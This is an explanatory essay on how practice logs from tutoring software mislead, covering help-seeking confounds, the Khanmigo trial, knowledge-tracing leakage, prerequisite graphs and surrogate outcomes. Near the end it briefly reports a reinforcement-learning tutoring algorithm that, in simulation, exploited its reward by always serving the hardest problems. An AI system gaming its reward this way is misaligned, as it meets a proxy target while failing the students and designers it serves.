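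Vanacore and colleagues estimated that human help had a positive effect. They used two years of logs from 12 schools on Eedi, a mathematics platform where students could open a text chat with one of seventeen experienced teachers at any time. The median chat lasted 4.2 minutes. The researchers compared 5,163 tutored attempts with 91,449 attempts at the same problems by students who never used the chat. A neural network condensed each student's answers up to that point into 50 numbers, which the researchers used to predict both which students would ask for help and how each student would do next. They estimated that a chat raised the success rate on the next problem by 4.0 percentage points (95% interval 2.5 to 5.5) and on the first problem of the next skill by 2.7 points.

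Estimates for individual sessions ran from about −21 to +20 points. Each is a prediction based on how students with similar histories did. The standard deviation of these predictions is only 3.5 points, so most sessions probably have small positive estimates and the extremes may be largely noise. Cutting off a student's access to the chat because the model predicted a 20-point loss for her would be rash.

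The researchers also compared kinds of session and found that moderately long chats had larger estimated effects than short ones. This doesn't mean that tutors should prolong their chats. A chat may be short because the student gave up or because she needed only one sentence of help.

As a placebo test, they applied their method to a problem three places *before* the chat, which the chat can't have affected, so the estimate should be zero. It was −1.67 points, with an interval of −3.10 to −0.24. They call this non-significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran, but the uncorrected interval excludes zero. This suggests that tutored students were already doing a little worse than untutored ones with the same recorded history, in which case the estimate of 4.0 points is too low. A test three problems back also can't detect confusion that began with the problem itself, which would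 also make the estimate too low.

One design choice could have the opposite effect. The researchers measured the outcome on the next problem that a student attempted without help. If she opened another chat on the following problem, they used a later one, which she presumably felt able to do alone. Students who never used the chat had no problems skipped in this way. When the researchers widened the comparison group to include students who had used the chat earlier, the estimate fell to 2.2 points.

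Adding a pretest, school, gender and a marker of family disadvantage barely changed the result, at 3.9. Vanacore and colleagues take this as a sign that the answer histories had already captured the important differences. But this is limited evidence, because none of the added variables measures momentary confusion either. The researchers also calculate that a hidden confounder would have to be at least three times as predictive as their strongest variables to reduce the effect to zero, which they think is unlikely.

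### Why the signs differ

The findings could disagree partly because the help differed. A teacher in a chat can find out what a student has misunderstood, while an explanation on ASSISTments is the same for everyone who opens it. The studies also measured different outcomes. Sales and Pane used a test at the end of the year, by which time a habit of asking for help might have done harm that would not show up on the next problem.

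Any remaining confounding by indication would push all three results downward. A negative estimate is therefore weak evidence that help does harm, since useful help given to struggling students could produce the same number. A positive estimate is harder to attribute to this confounding. In the ASSISTments study, changing the comparison group removed an apparent loss of 18.5 points, so differences of that size between groups of students are quite plausible.

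Randomised experiments avoid the problem, though Vanacore and colleagues point out that refusing help to a struggling student is often unethical. Sales and Pane describe two such experiments. Anderson and colleagues (1995) randomly assigned students to versions of the Cognitive Tutor with different kinds of feedback. Students who could ask for hints finished sooner, but the researchers detected no effect on learning. Singh and colleagues (2011) found larger gains on ASSISTments when students had both hints and immediate error messages, but the design couldn't separate the effects of the two. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in a single class, that randomised access to an AI tutor and whether students had to use it after mistakes. AI help improved accuracy on the next question, but gains on a test a week later were small and uncertain.

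None of these experiments found that offering help did harm. The negative estimates from logs probably reflect who asks for help, and when, more than the effect of the help itself. Some students may still lose by asking, especially those who click through the hints to get the answer. In *Confounding Carelessness?*, Fancsali analysed logs from 102 adults on the Cognitive Tutor and found evidence that "gaming the system", getting through the material without learning it, lowers exam scores. In the same data, boredom and confusion were associated with better learning, and carelessness had a correlation of 0.56 with the final exam. That correlation doesn't show that carelessness raises grades, because carelessness here meant wrong answers from students who probably knew the skill, so a student had to know a good deal to get a high carelessness score.

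### Minutes of use and test scores

Usage figures tend to make a product look more effective than it is. LA School Report quotes a school district as saying that its pupils made progress in phonics if they used a program for the recommended number of minutes. Such claims are common and often describe the results accurately. But a child who completes the recommended minutes every week may also attend regularly, have a well-organised teacher and not mind the work, and she might have progressed with a different program or a book. Progress also makes the software more pleasant to use, so learning can cause usage as well as result from it.

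Oreopoulos and Low cite what Laurence Holt calls the "5 percent problem," an extreme form of self-selection in which a platform's best results often come from the small minority of students who chose to use it heavily. When schools give extra sessions to the students who are furthest behind, the bias can reverse and make the software look less effective than it is.

### The Khanmigo trial

From 2024 to 2026, Oreopoulos and Low ran a randomised trial of Khan Academy's practice site and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which offers hints and questions but not answers. In each of 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades who needed remedial mathematics used the site in their usual daily sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. The other grades continued their normal remedial lessons, which often included other practice software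 but no AI tutor. They assigned 28 grade groups to the program and 25 to the comparison.

Assignment raised scores on the district's mathematics test by about 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. The estimated effect over a school year was 0.02 standard deviations in the first year, 0.08 in the second and 0.06 for both together. Only the second-year estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level, and the trial was too small to show that the effect differed between the two years.

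These figures include everyone assigned, even students who later left the remedial sessions because their scores had improved. Dropping those students would have removed some of the students the program helped most. Oreopoulos and Low found that the assigned students who remained in the sessions had starting scores 0.09 standard deviations below those of the remaining comparison students. With everyone included, the gap was half that size and could have been due to chance.

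In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, chose to "anchor on" a larger gain of 0.14 standard deviations, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. Oreopoulos and Low calculated this figure by scaling up the second-year effect of 0.084, because assigned students spent only about 60% of their terms in the sessions. The result still rests on the random assignment, so it is much better than a comparison of keen users with everyone else. But the calculation assumes that students gained nothing from the program in terms after they had left, and if they did gain, 0.14 is too high. The smaller figure is a better estimate of what will happen when a district adopts the program.

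The assigned grades got a different practice site, problems matched to their test scores and the AI tutor Khanmigo all at once, so neither number measures the effect of the tutor alone. Students in these grades averaged about 30 minutes of practice a week but made little use of the tutor. In the second year, 96% of the 563 students with detailed records sent Khanmigo at least one message. The median student wrote to it on a third of her practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. About 39% were bare answers to the tutor's questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts.

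Oreopoulos and Low report the correlation between usage and scores among the assigned students. They also report the effect that one kind of use would have if random assignment changed scores only through that use. Both columns below are in standard deviations of the mathematics score, but the comparison is rough because the first column covers a term and the second a school year.

| One more per week | Correlation with scores among assigned students | Effect of assignment per unit of use |
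|---|---|---|
| Skill mastered | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Chat with Khanmigo | 0.006 | 0.040 |

The chat row shows how misleading either calculation could be. The 0.006 may reflect which students like to chat, or how often they are stuck. The 0.040 comes from attributing everything the assignment did to the chats, including half an hour of practice a week. Oreopoulos and Low say it is hard to believe that a conversation could have this effect.

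Among students who had mastered the same number of skills, the correlation for chats fell to about zero (−0.001). The paper rightly treats this as a description, not as proof that the tutor was useless. If a chat helps a student master a skill, holding the number of mastered skills constant hides that benefit.

The usage correlations here are smaller than the corresponding experimental figures, so this trial doesn't show the exaggeration that Holt describes. This may be because the compulsory sessions gave keen students less opportunity to use the software more than others.

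Eames and colleagues (2026) offer a better clue about the AI tutor, from outside the trial. They used differences in practice between classrooms to estimate what students gain from Khan Academy without Khanmigo. The gain was 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice over a year, rising to 0.0086 in classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. The Tennessee trial's estimate, 0.0072, falls between the two. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the test scores can be explained without the AI tutor, though they can't rule out that it helped when students used it.

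To find out whether more use would raise scores, researchers have to change how much students use the software. Carly Robinson and colleagues did this with an AI literacy tutor in two high-poverty US districts. Oreopoulos and Low report that assigning human tutors to encourage the children increased their use of the software but not their achievement. That doesn't settle whether the recommended amount would work, because the plan was two 30-minute sessions and the children averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. In *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), Robinson told Chalkbeat, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

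## False patterns made by the platform's rules, measurements and student models

The misleading patterns in data on help and usage came mostly from students' choices. An adaptive tutor can also create such patterns through its rules for moving students on from a topic, ordering problems and recording answers. These patterns look like facts about learning, and a developer who adjusts the tutor to fit them can make it worse.

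### Who is left in the logs

Suppose a tutor releases students from a topic as soon as they get three problems in a row right. Of 1,000 students, 500 are quick and have a 90% chance of getting any problem right. The other 500 have a 40% chance on the first problem and gain 2 percentage points with each one after it. On the third problem, 67% of all answers are right, but on the fourth only 56% are. No student got worse; the average fell because about 73% of the quick students left after three right answers, while 93% of the slower ones stayed. A developer might conclude that practice stops working after three problems and limit the topic to three, which would cut off the students who were still improving.

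In *Impact of Data Collection on Interpretation and Evaluation of Student Models*, Pelánek, Řihák and Papoušek (2016) simulated students whose ability rose by 0.15 with every problem. When all the students did all the problems, the error rate fell steadily. When students stopped after three right answers in a row, the error curve was noisier and much flatter, although they were learning just as fast. The paper calls this mastery attrition bias.

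Attrition can also distort a fitted student model. Researchers generated answers from Bayesian knowledge tracing itself, so the model was exactly right for the data, and then tried to recover the model's four parameters.

| | True value | Fitted when everyone does 20 problems | Fitted when students stop after three right in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Learning rate | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
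| Slip rate | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Guess rate | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The flattened curve made practice look less useful than it was, but here the fitted learning rate is almost three times too high. A slip rate of 0.52 would mean that students who know the skill get most problems wrong, which should make a developer suspicious. With the true values, a student needs four right answers in a row to reach the usual mastery threshold of 0.95, but only two with the distorted values. If nobody catches the error, a tutor using them would move students on much too early.

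When students decide when to stop, the bias can go in the opposite direction. Pelánek and colleagues give the example of a group in which half the students always get 50% right and the other half always get 80%. Nobody learns anything, and the success rate on the first problem is 65%. If there are 100 students of each kind, and 80 of the weaker and 20 of the stronger give up before the tenth problem, the success rate on that problem is 74%, and the practice appears to be working.

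Researchers who test models on students' last attempts can have the same problem. Suppose students answer at random and are right half the time, so the best possible model always forecasts a 0.5 chance of a right answer. If the software has students practice until they get three right answers in a row, every completed sequence ends with three right answers. A model that always forecasts 0.7 would score better on those last attempts.

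### Order, difficulty and learning

Most courses sensibly put easier problems first, but if every student follows the same order, the logs can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of difficulty. Suppose students attempt ten problems and 75% get each one right, which means that each problem is 1.1 below the students' ability on the Rasch scale when they reach it. The problems may all be equally hard and teach nothing, or each may add 0.5 to the students' ability and be followed by one that is 0.5 harder. As Pelánek and colleagues point out, the probabilities are identical in both cases, so logs from any number of students couldn't show which explanation is right.

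*Item Ordering Biases in Educational Data* (Čechák and Pelánek, 2019) illustrates the problem with simulated data. A steady 75% success rate can mean that students are learning as the problems get harder, or that the problems are equally hard and students are learning nothing. The difference is fundamental for a designer, as Pelánek says elsewhere, because the first sequence keeps pace with students' learning, as a course should, while the second wastes their time. The developers could find out which they have by giving the tenth problem first to some randomly chosen students. If the problems are equally hard, 75% would get it right. If difficulty has been rising by 0.5 with each problem, only about 3% would.

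In real sequences, students may also do badly on the first few problems because the interface is new to them, and on the last few because they are tired.

Matching problems to students' ability also hides differences in difficulty. A tutor set to a 75% success rate gives hard problems to strong students and easy ones to weak students, so every problem ends up with a success rate near 75%. A developer who judged difficulty by that rate would think all the problems were equally hard, and might give beginners hard problems that only strong students had tried.

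The Elo method takes account of who answered, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Pelánek and colleagues randomly assigned users of a Czech geography site to four versions. Each version chose the place to ask about either adaptively or at random, and chose the wrong options in one of the same two ways. Each collected between 200,000 and 250,000 answers. The estimated difficulty of European countries depended much more on which version supplied the data than on whether the researchers used Elo or the plain success rate.

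### Right answers that mislead

If a log records only whether each answer was right, copied answers look the same as honest ones. On his own platform, Pelánek found substantial cheating in reading comprehension exercises, but only in the harder ones, which made them seem easier than the simple ones. If half the students copy the correct answers and 40% of the others solve the exercise themselves, the recorded success rate is 70%.

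Copying also lowers honest students' ability ratings. With K at 0.4, if a student has a 40% chance of answering this exercise correctly but the Elo formula now predicts 70%, a wrong answer reduces her rating by 0.28 points instead of 0.16. More data would not average this error out, because the cheating is concentrated in certain exercises.

Unfinished problems can also mislead the tutor. If the tutor ignores them, a hard programming task may look easier than it is, because the students who finish it are mostly advanced. If it counts them as wrong, a student who only opened the task out of curiosity looks unable to do it. Rapid guessing and biased automatic grading also distort the record, and both can start feedback loops.

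An honest right answer can also mislead if the student reached it by wrong reasoning. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gives the example of (−8) − (−5). A student works out that 8 minus 5 is 3 and writes −3 because there are negatives in the question. The answer is right, but the same rule would also give −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

Bayesian knowledge tracing treats each right answer from a student who lacks the skill as an independent lucky guess. At a guess rate of 0.20, three lucky guesses in a row have a probability of 0.008. But a student with the wrong rule for negatives will get every problem right when the first number is further from zero, as in (−9) − (−2) or (−6) − (−1). Starting from the prior of 0.40 in the first section's example, three such problems would raise the tutor's estimate that she knows the skill to 0.989, and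 the tutor would move her on.

Imran and Bulathwela looked for such cases in 20,964 responses to 15 multiple-choice questions on Eedi, where students had also written a short explanation of each answer. Expert raters had identified 343 right answers with flawed reasoning, fewer than 2% of all responses. Two questions accounted for 71% of the 343, the subtraction above and solving A/10 = 9/15 for A. Students can get 6 for the second by spotting that 9 − 3 = 6, without understanding proportion. On 2y = 24, where the usual mistakes don't lead to 12, the rate was 0.06%.

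The trap therefore probably has little effect on a student's average over a whole course, but it could badly distort the estimate for a topic where a common mistake happens to give the right answers. Question writers can prevent much of this by working through each question using the known mistakes and changing the numbers if any of them gives the right answer.

Imran and Bulathwela also tested whether software could identify these students from their explanations. T5, a small language model that they trained on Eedi responses, detected 57% of the 61 cases in the test set. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose commercial model, detected 84%. The smaller models seem to have learned to treat a right answer as evidence of right reasoning. In an exploratory analysis, the student's answer influenced a model's output more than the explanation did in cases the model missed, and less in cases it detected.

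Because the cases are so rare, even Gemini would raise about four false alarms for every real one. In a follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) found that Gemma 4, a model small enough for consumer hardware, also caught 84%, but with about eight false alarms for every real case. They propose assessing the answer and the method separately, as examiners do. A student whose method is in doubt would get a second question where the suspected mistake would give a wrong answer, such as (−5) − (−8) for the student above. They had not yet tried such questions on students.

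### What neural student models pick up

Deep knowledge tracing, which Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the four numbers of the Bayesian model with a neural network. The network processes a student's answers in order, using the skill each problem tests and whether the answer was right. After each answer, it updates a list of numbers that summarises the student's history, and uses the list to predict her chance of a right answer on every skill in the course. Standard Bayesian knowledge tracing treats each skill separately, but in this model an answer on fractions can change the prediction for decimals. Developers train the network only to predict the next answer, so training favours any pattern in the logs that improves this prediction.

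The simplest such pattern is how often the student has been right so far. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how well it predicts students' answers. On a cleaned set of ASSISTments logs from 2009, deep knowledge tracing had an AUC of 0.720, while a student's past success rate across all skills alone reached 0.674. A model built from decision trees reached 0.717 using only five running figures: the success rate overall, on the current skill and over the last ten problems, the number of attempts at the skill, and the position in the sequence. On logs from 2012, the decision-tree model reached 0.697 and deep knowledge tracing 0.700.

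Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the network uses the same figures. Padi and colleagues also used standard settings for all the models, and a carefully tuned network might do better. But their result means that a high AUC is weak evidence that a network is tracking which skills a student knows.

This matters when a tutor uses the forecast for a single skill to decide what to teach. Suppose a student has done well on everything so far but has not yet worked on probability. A network that relies mostly on her overall success rate will forecast a high score on probability, and that forecast may be about right on average for students like her. But if the tutor skips the topic for all of them, those who don't know it won't get the chance to learn it.

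Another shortcut came from the way ASSISTments stored its data. In one release of the 2009 logs, a problem that tests two skills takes up two consecutive rows with the same mark. A wrong answer to a problem on area and multiplication, for example, is recorded once under each skill. A model that has processed the first row can predict the second by repeating its mark. This is an example of label leakage, in which the answer a model has to predict gets into its inputs.

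Padi and colleagues found that 176,103 of the 459,208 rows with a skill label were repeats. A student's success rate over the last ten answers predicted the next one with an AUC of 0.965 on the repeated rows and 0.674 on the first copies. Padi and colleagues also cite work by Xiong and colleagues in which removing the repeats lowered the AUC of deep knowledge tracing from about 0.86 to between 0.73 and 0.75. Tutoring software in a classroom has to make its prediction before the student answers, so it can't draw on an earlier copy of the same answer. The lower figures are therefore the better guide to how the model would perform there.

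Leakage can be subtle enough that people miss it even when they are trying to prevent it. Padi and colleagues wanted to give their model the average success rate on each problem, and at first they left out the answer being predicted. Suppose 7 of 10 students got a problem right. Without a student's own answer, the average is 6/9 if she was right and 7/9 if she was wrong, so it reveals her answer. The model learned this pattern, which was useless for new students, and its AUC on them fell from about 0.77 to about 0.63. The researchers fixed the leak by calculating each average from a separate group of rows.

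### From correlated skills to prerequisites

Once a model links skills, people may infer that A should be taught before B just because students who know A tend to know B. An early industrial example is a 2013 white paper by Knewton, a US company that supplied recommendation software for online courses. Knewton reported a very high correlation between mastery of fractions and mastery of exponentiation. It also wrote that its models might reveal how far mastery of fractions "helps students master decimals", which is a causal claim. Its courses used a "Knowledge Graph" of concepts, in which prerequisite links helped to decide each student's path.

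Experts may have set many of those links by hand, and some are surely right. Knewton's evidence in the paper is that the pass rate in remedial mathematics at Arizona State University rose from 66% to 75% in the year the course adopted the software. This compares different students in different years and covers the whole course, so it doesn't test the individual links.

Mastery of two skills can correlate even when neither skill helps students learn the other. Suppose half the students attend regularly and have an 80% chance of mastering any skill, while the other half have a 40% chance. Suppose also that learning fractions has no effect on learning decimals, or the reverse. Even so, 67% of the students who know fractions will also know decimals, compared with 50% of those who don't.

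A difference in difficulty alone can make one skill look like a prerequisite for another. If 900 of 1,000 students master an easy skill, 300 master a hard one and the two are unrelated, about 630 will know only the easy skill and about 30 only the hard one, so it would look as though students can hardly ever learn the hard skill without the easy one.

Hong, Karbasi and Pottie (2025), in *Extracting Causal Relations in Deep Knowledge Tracing*, go further than Knewton and argue that deep knowledge tracing works well because it captures prerequisites "as a causal structure". Their method gives every pair of exercises an influence score, where an exercise is a type of problem such as adding decimals. They feed a trained network one right answer after another on exercise i until its forecasts settle, and then record its forecast z(j|i) for each exercise j. The score is

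influence of i on j = z(j|i) / sum over k of z(k|i)

and they interpret a high score as a sign that i is a prerequisite for j.

The formula doesn't compare the forecast for j with what it was before the right answers on i. Suppose the forecast for an easy exercise stays at 0.90 after those answers, while the forecast for a hard one rises from 0.40 to 0.60. If the sum includes only these two exercises, the easy one scores 0.60 and the hard one 0.40, although only the hard one's forecast changed.

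In one of the paper's examples, a simulated student masters adding and subtracting decimals. The three highest forecasts are then for ordering integers, multiplying and dividing integers, and adding whole numbers. Hong and colleagues see this as a strength of the method, because these topics are more closely related to decimals than the geometry exercises selected using an older score. The forecasts make sense, but treating decimals as a prerequisite for these topics would get the order backwards, since schools normally teach children to add whole numbers before decimals.

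The researchers then discarded every arrow below a cut-off, which they set just high enough that the remaining arrows formed no loops. Graphs without loops are a standard way to represent causes, but deleting enough arrows will remove the loops from any graph, so the lack of loops is no evidence that the remaining arrows are causal.

Their main test measured prediction. They kept only the exercises with at least one arrow, trained a new network on the answers to those, and compared its AUC with the average from five random sets of the same size. They did this with both their own score and the older one from Piech and colleagues, which uses a single right answer.

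| ASSISTments logs | Older score: linked exercises | Random sets | New score: linked exercises | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.905 | 0.859 | 0.875 | 0.851 |
| 2012 | 0.727 | 0.721 | 0.758 | 0.721 |
| 2017 | 0.718 | 0.704 | 0.712 | 0.703 |

The linked exercises led to better predictions than the random sets in all six comparisons, although four of the leads were less than two standard deviations of the random sets. But the new network receives only the answers, not the arrows. Reversing every arrow would leave the same exercises linked, so the training data and the AUC would be the same. The test therefore can't distinguish "fractions before decimals" from "decimals before fractions", and the better predictions can't show that the graph's arrows are causal.

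The linked exercises may be easier to predict. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the sets could differ in topic, difficulty or the kinds of students who did them, and that some arrows may reflect indirect correlations. Label leakage is also possible in the 2009 logs, where the random sets score about 0.86. Deep knowledge tracing scored close to that before Xiong and colleagues removed the repeated rows. Hong and colleagues used a corrected release, so the similar scores may be a coincidence. But if any repeats remained, skills that share problems would have both strong links and very predictable answers.

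To find out whether one skill helps with another, someone has to change what students learn. A tutor could take students who know neither fractions nor decimals, randomly assign half to start with fractions and half with decimals, give both groups the same total time, and later test everyone on both. If the fractions-first group did better, that would justify teaching fractions first, but it would not show that fractions must come first, because the other group might still have learned decimals reasonably well.

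In 2009, Pardos and Heffernan worked on a smaller scale. They analysed sets of three questions on a single skill, which tutoring software had presented in random order, and looked for rules such as "question A should go before B" that reliably improved learning. This is the right kind of evidence for a claim about order, but ordering questions within one skill is very different from ordering topics in a course.

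A tutor that enforces a prerequisite can't collect evidence against it. Pelánek and colleagues explain that when a student can solve problems on B but has trouble with A, it is a sign that A isn't needed for B. If the tutor offers B only to students who have mastered A, no such student appears in the logs, and a mistaken prerequisite will seem to have no exceptions.

### What feature attributions explain

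Padi and colleagues mainly study how to explain a student model's forecasts. They gave a decision-tree model 13 features, such as the difficulty of the problem and the time since the student last practised the skill, and used a method called SHAP to divide each forecast's difference from the average forecast among them. If the average is 0.70 and one student's forecast is 0.45, the difference is −0.25. SHAP might attribute −0.15 of it to the difficulty of the problem, −0.12 to her low success rate on the skill and +0.02 to the other features.

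The problem's difficulty had the most influence on the model's predictions in both sets of logs, followed by the student's past success on the skill. To check that the model depended on the features SHAP ranked highest, the researchers retrained it without them. On the 2012 logs, the AUC fell from 0.777 to 0.647 without the top five features, but only to an average of 0.750 without five random ones. The ranking hardly changed when they split the students differently.

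A stable ranking can still reflect a fault in the data. In an earlier version of the study, which included the repeated rows, features describing the recency and spacing of practice ranked highest in the 2009 logs. Padi and colleagues had grouped the success rate over the last ten answers with these features, and on repeated rows that rate included the answer the model had to predict. They withdrew the finding after cleaning the logs.

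Even with clean data, they decline to call the attributions causal. Removing a feature shows how much the model's forecasts depend on it, but they state that this doesn't establish that the feature affects how students perform. They also treat their readings of individual students as hypotheses, not teaching recommendations. Response time shows why this caution is sensible. Slower answers lowered the forecast in both sets of logs, probably because unsure students take longer. If a tutor added a countdown in response, students would answer faster, but they would know no more and might well make more mistakes.

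## Success in practice and lasting learning

In Padi and colleagues' model, a student's past success on a skill was one of the strongest influences on the forecast of her next answer. Policies that adjust difficulty depend on much the same measure. Students who get more practice problems right tend to score higher on later tests, but raising the success rate does not necessarily raise test scores. A tutor can always raise the success rate by giving easier problems or more help, and students may learn no more as a result, or even less.

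### Performance and learning

In *Learning Versus Performance* (2015), a review of decades of experiments, Soderstrom and Bjork define performance as what people can do during or just after practice, which may be temporary. They define learning as a relatively lasting change in knowledge or skill that people can still use later and in new situations. Practice logs record performance. Measuring learning requires testing students later, without the cues and help they had while practising.

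Success in practice and lasting learning can move in opposite directions. Rohrer and Taylor (2007) taught college students to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids. One group practised one kind of solid at a time, and the other did the problems in mixed order. During practice, the first group got 89% right and the mixed-order group 60%. On a test a week later, the first group got 20% right and the mixed-order group 63%. Students who do the same kind of problem several times in a row can keep using one formula without deciding which formula fits, and the test required that decision. The experiment was small, and few reversals are this large, but tutoring software that chose the order with the higher practice score would have chosen the one that led to less lasting learning.

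### When a surrogate can stand in for the goal

A surrogate outcome is a quick or cheap measurement that stands in for the result people care about. Doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes, because strokes may take years to occur. For tutoring software, the obvious surrogate is success in practice, because the software can measure it after every problem, while the final test may be months away.

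In a hypothetical school with equal numbers of weak, middling and strong students, a coin toss decides whether each student practises on standard or easier problems.

| Students | Standard problems: practice success | Standard problems: final test | Easier problems: practice success | Easier problems: final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 40% | 75% | 35% |
| Middling | 70% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
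| Strong | 90% | 80% | 95% | 75% |
| Average | 70% | 60% | 85% | 55% |

Among students given standard problems, each extra point of practice success goes with an extra point on the final test. A developer who assumes that practice success causes the higher test scores will expect a switch to easier problems, which raises practice success by 15 points, to raise test scores by the same amount. The easier problems actually lower test scores by 5 points, perhaps because they leave out a step that the test includes, so the developer overestimates their effect by 20 points.

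Combining the records from both versions would not expose the error. Across all the students in the table, the correlation between practice success and test score is still about 0.73, because the differences between students are much larger than the effect of the problems.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what have become the standard conditions for a surrogate. It must be associated with the real outcome, and it must also capture the action's whole effect on that outcome. For the school, this second requirement is

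P(test score | practice success, version) = P(test score | practice success)

Once we know how well a student did in practice, knowing which version she used must not improve our prediction of her test score. The example badly fails this condition, because a student with 75% practice success would score about 65% on the test if she had worked on standard problems, but 35% if she had worked on easier ones.

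Checking this condition requires final test scores from both versions, and developers who have those scores from a randomised trial can choose between the versions without the surrogate. A more useful check is to compare many randomised trials of similar changes. If the changes that raised practice success most also raised test scores most, developers have some reason to judge the next change of that kind by practice success alone. This evidence may not apply to other kinds of change. For example, practice success might be a decent guide to which of two explanations is clearer, provided that students then attempt the same problems unaided, but a bad guide to how hard the problems should be.

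### Randomising the difficulty

*Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (Lomas et al., 2013) describes two experiments, with about 10,000 and 70,000 players, that varied the difficulty of an online game in which players estimate where numbers lie on a line. In almost all cases, people played more when the game was easier, although game designers often assume that moderate difficulty is best for keeping people playing. The versions that people played most also produced the slowest learning.

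Extra playing time can make up for slower learning. A student who learns two-thirds as much from each problem but does twice as many learns a third more overall. Easy problems may therefore be a reasonable choice on a website that people can leave whenever they like, but a poor one in a lesson of fixed length.

Papoušek, Stanislav and Pelánek (2016) tested different target success rates in *Impact of Question Difficulty on Engagement and Learning*. They randomly assigned users of a Czech geography site to questions aimed at success rates of 95%, 80%, 65% or 50%. Because success rates on questions of different difficulty can't be compared directly, they measured learning with randomly chosen questions that the site asked at regular intervals. Easy questions kept people answering more in the short term, but difficult ones were better for long-term engagement and learning. This is fairly direct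 evidence against choosing a target because it makes practice go smoothly. It doesn't show that 50% would suit algebra, where a wrong answer can take up ten minutes of a student's time instead of a few seconds.

Engagement is also a surrogate for learning and needs the same scrutiny as success in practice. *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier* (Bailey, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 7,750 users of an English-learning app for children in India. Recommending stories to suit each child raised engagement by 60% in one section of the app and by 14% overall. The children also spent more time reading and finished more difficult stories. These results are encouraging, but none of them comes from a reading test.

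### The Python course in Taipei

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on problem order in an AI-assisted course. Students from ten high schools took a five-month Python course with a final exam. They all had the same video lectures and the same chatbot, which was designed to give hints without giving answers. The researchers randomly assigned half the students to a fixed sequence of problems that went from easy to hard within each module. For the other half, an algorithm chose each problem from four levels of difficulty. Both groups had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in every module.

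On a handwritten exam with no devices, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.28). That is roughly the difference between the 50th and 56th percentiles.

This result covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. Under rules they had set in advance, the researchers excluded 94 students with no exam result and 29 whom proctors had flagged for cheating. They also excluded 154 final-year students, because technical delays meant the algorithm started working only about halfway through those students' shortened course. That reason is sensible, and excluding a whole year group from both arms of the experiment doesn't undo the random assignment. But with the final-year students included, the estimate falls to about 0.115 and just misses significance at the 5% level.

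Much of the publicity repeated a different figure, "six to nine months" of extra schooling. To get it, Chung and colleagues divided 0.15 by the 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations that students gain in a school year in high-performing countries, according to a World Bank framework. The arithmetic is right, but the framework measures general skills, not progress in a first programming course. Chung called the conversion "not a perfect estimate" in The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*. Applying the same method to the whole confidence interval gives a range from less than one month to about 17. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that the research group Accelerate used a different conversion, equating 0.11 standard deviations on a mathematics test with about three months of learning. At that rate, the Taipei gain would be about four months.

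During practice, both groups solved almost the same number of problems, but the adaptive group got harder ones on average and spent about three minutes longer on each. It also made an estimated 77 more attempts per student over the course, or roughly one more for every two of the 150 or so required problems. Students had to solve each problem before going on to the next, so nearly all the additional attempts must have been wrong. The adaptive group therefore had a lower success rate per attempt, even though it learned more. A developer who used that rate to choose between the sequences would have kept the fixed one.

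It is less clear why the adaptive sequence worked. Chung and colleagues credit engagement, because time on the platform accounts for the entire gain in their mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the rest. But they randomly assigned only the sequence, not how long students spent on the platform. Diligent students spend longer and would probably score higher anyway, and the researchers accept that the analysis may not show causation. A moderately strong hidden factor would be enough to reduce the estimated role of time to zero.

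Difficulty itself is another possible explanation, since harder problems take longer. To test this, the researchers went back to a pilot in which some students had received problems of random difficulty. One extra level of difficulty was associated with an exam score 0.42 standard deviations higher, with a standard error of 0.36. This estimate comes from 28 students and is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of a full standard deviation.

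The algorithm also had a causal assumption built into it. It tracks how many serious attempts a student is likely to need, and assumes that this number falls towards a personal minimum as she practises. Each problem closes a share of the remaining gap equal to

1 − exp(−τ × (1.2 + a))

where τ is the student's learning speed and a is the difficulty, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. For a student with τ = 0.3, an easy problem closes 30% of the gap and a very hard one 72%. The researchers designed this rule by hand to match patterns in the pilot data, and they say plainly that it assumes harder problems teach more.

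The algorithm is not rewarded for raising exam scores either. It earns a full point when a problem's difficulty matches the level the researchers consider right for the student's estimated skill, and loses a quarter of a point for each level it is off. These points are also a surrogate, and they proved easy to exploit in simulation. A different algorithm trained on the same points learned to serve the hardest problems every time, probably because simulated students improve fastest on hard problems, so the hardest level soon becomes the "right" one. The researchers had to add a larger penalty for starting with problems that were too hard.

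In the same simulations, the algorithm the researchers chose averaged 0.94 points per problem, and a fixed sequence averaged 0.58. Those scores measure how well each one meets the researchers' own target when students behave as the formula assumes. The exam is much better evidence because it tested the whole policy on real students and didn't depend on those assumptions.

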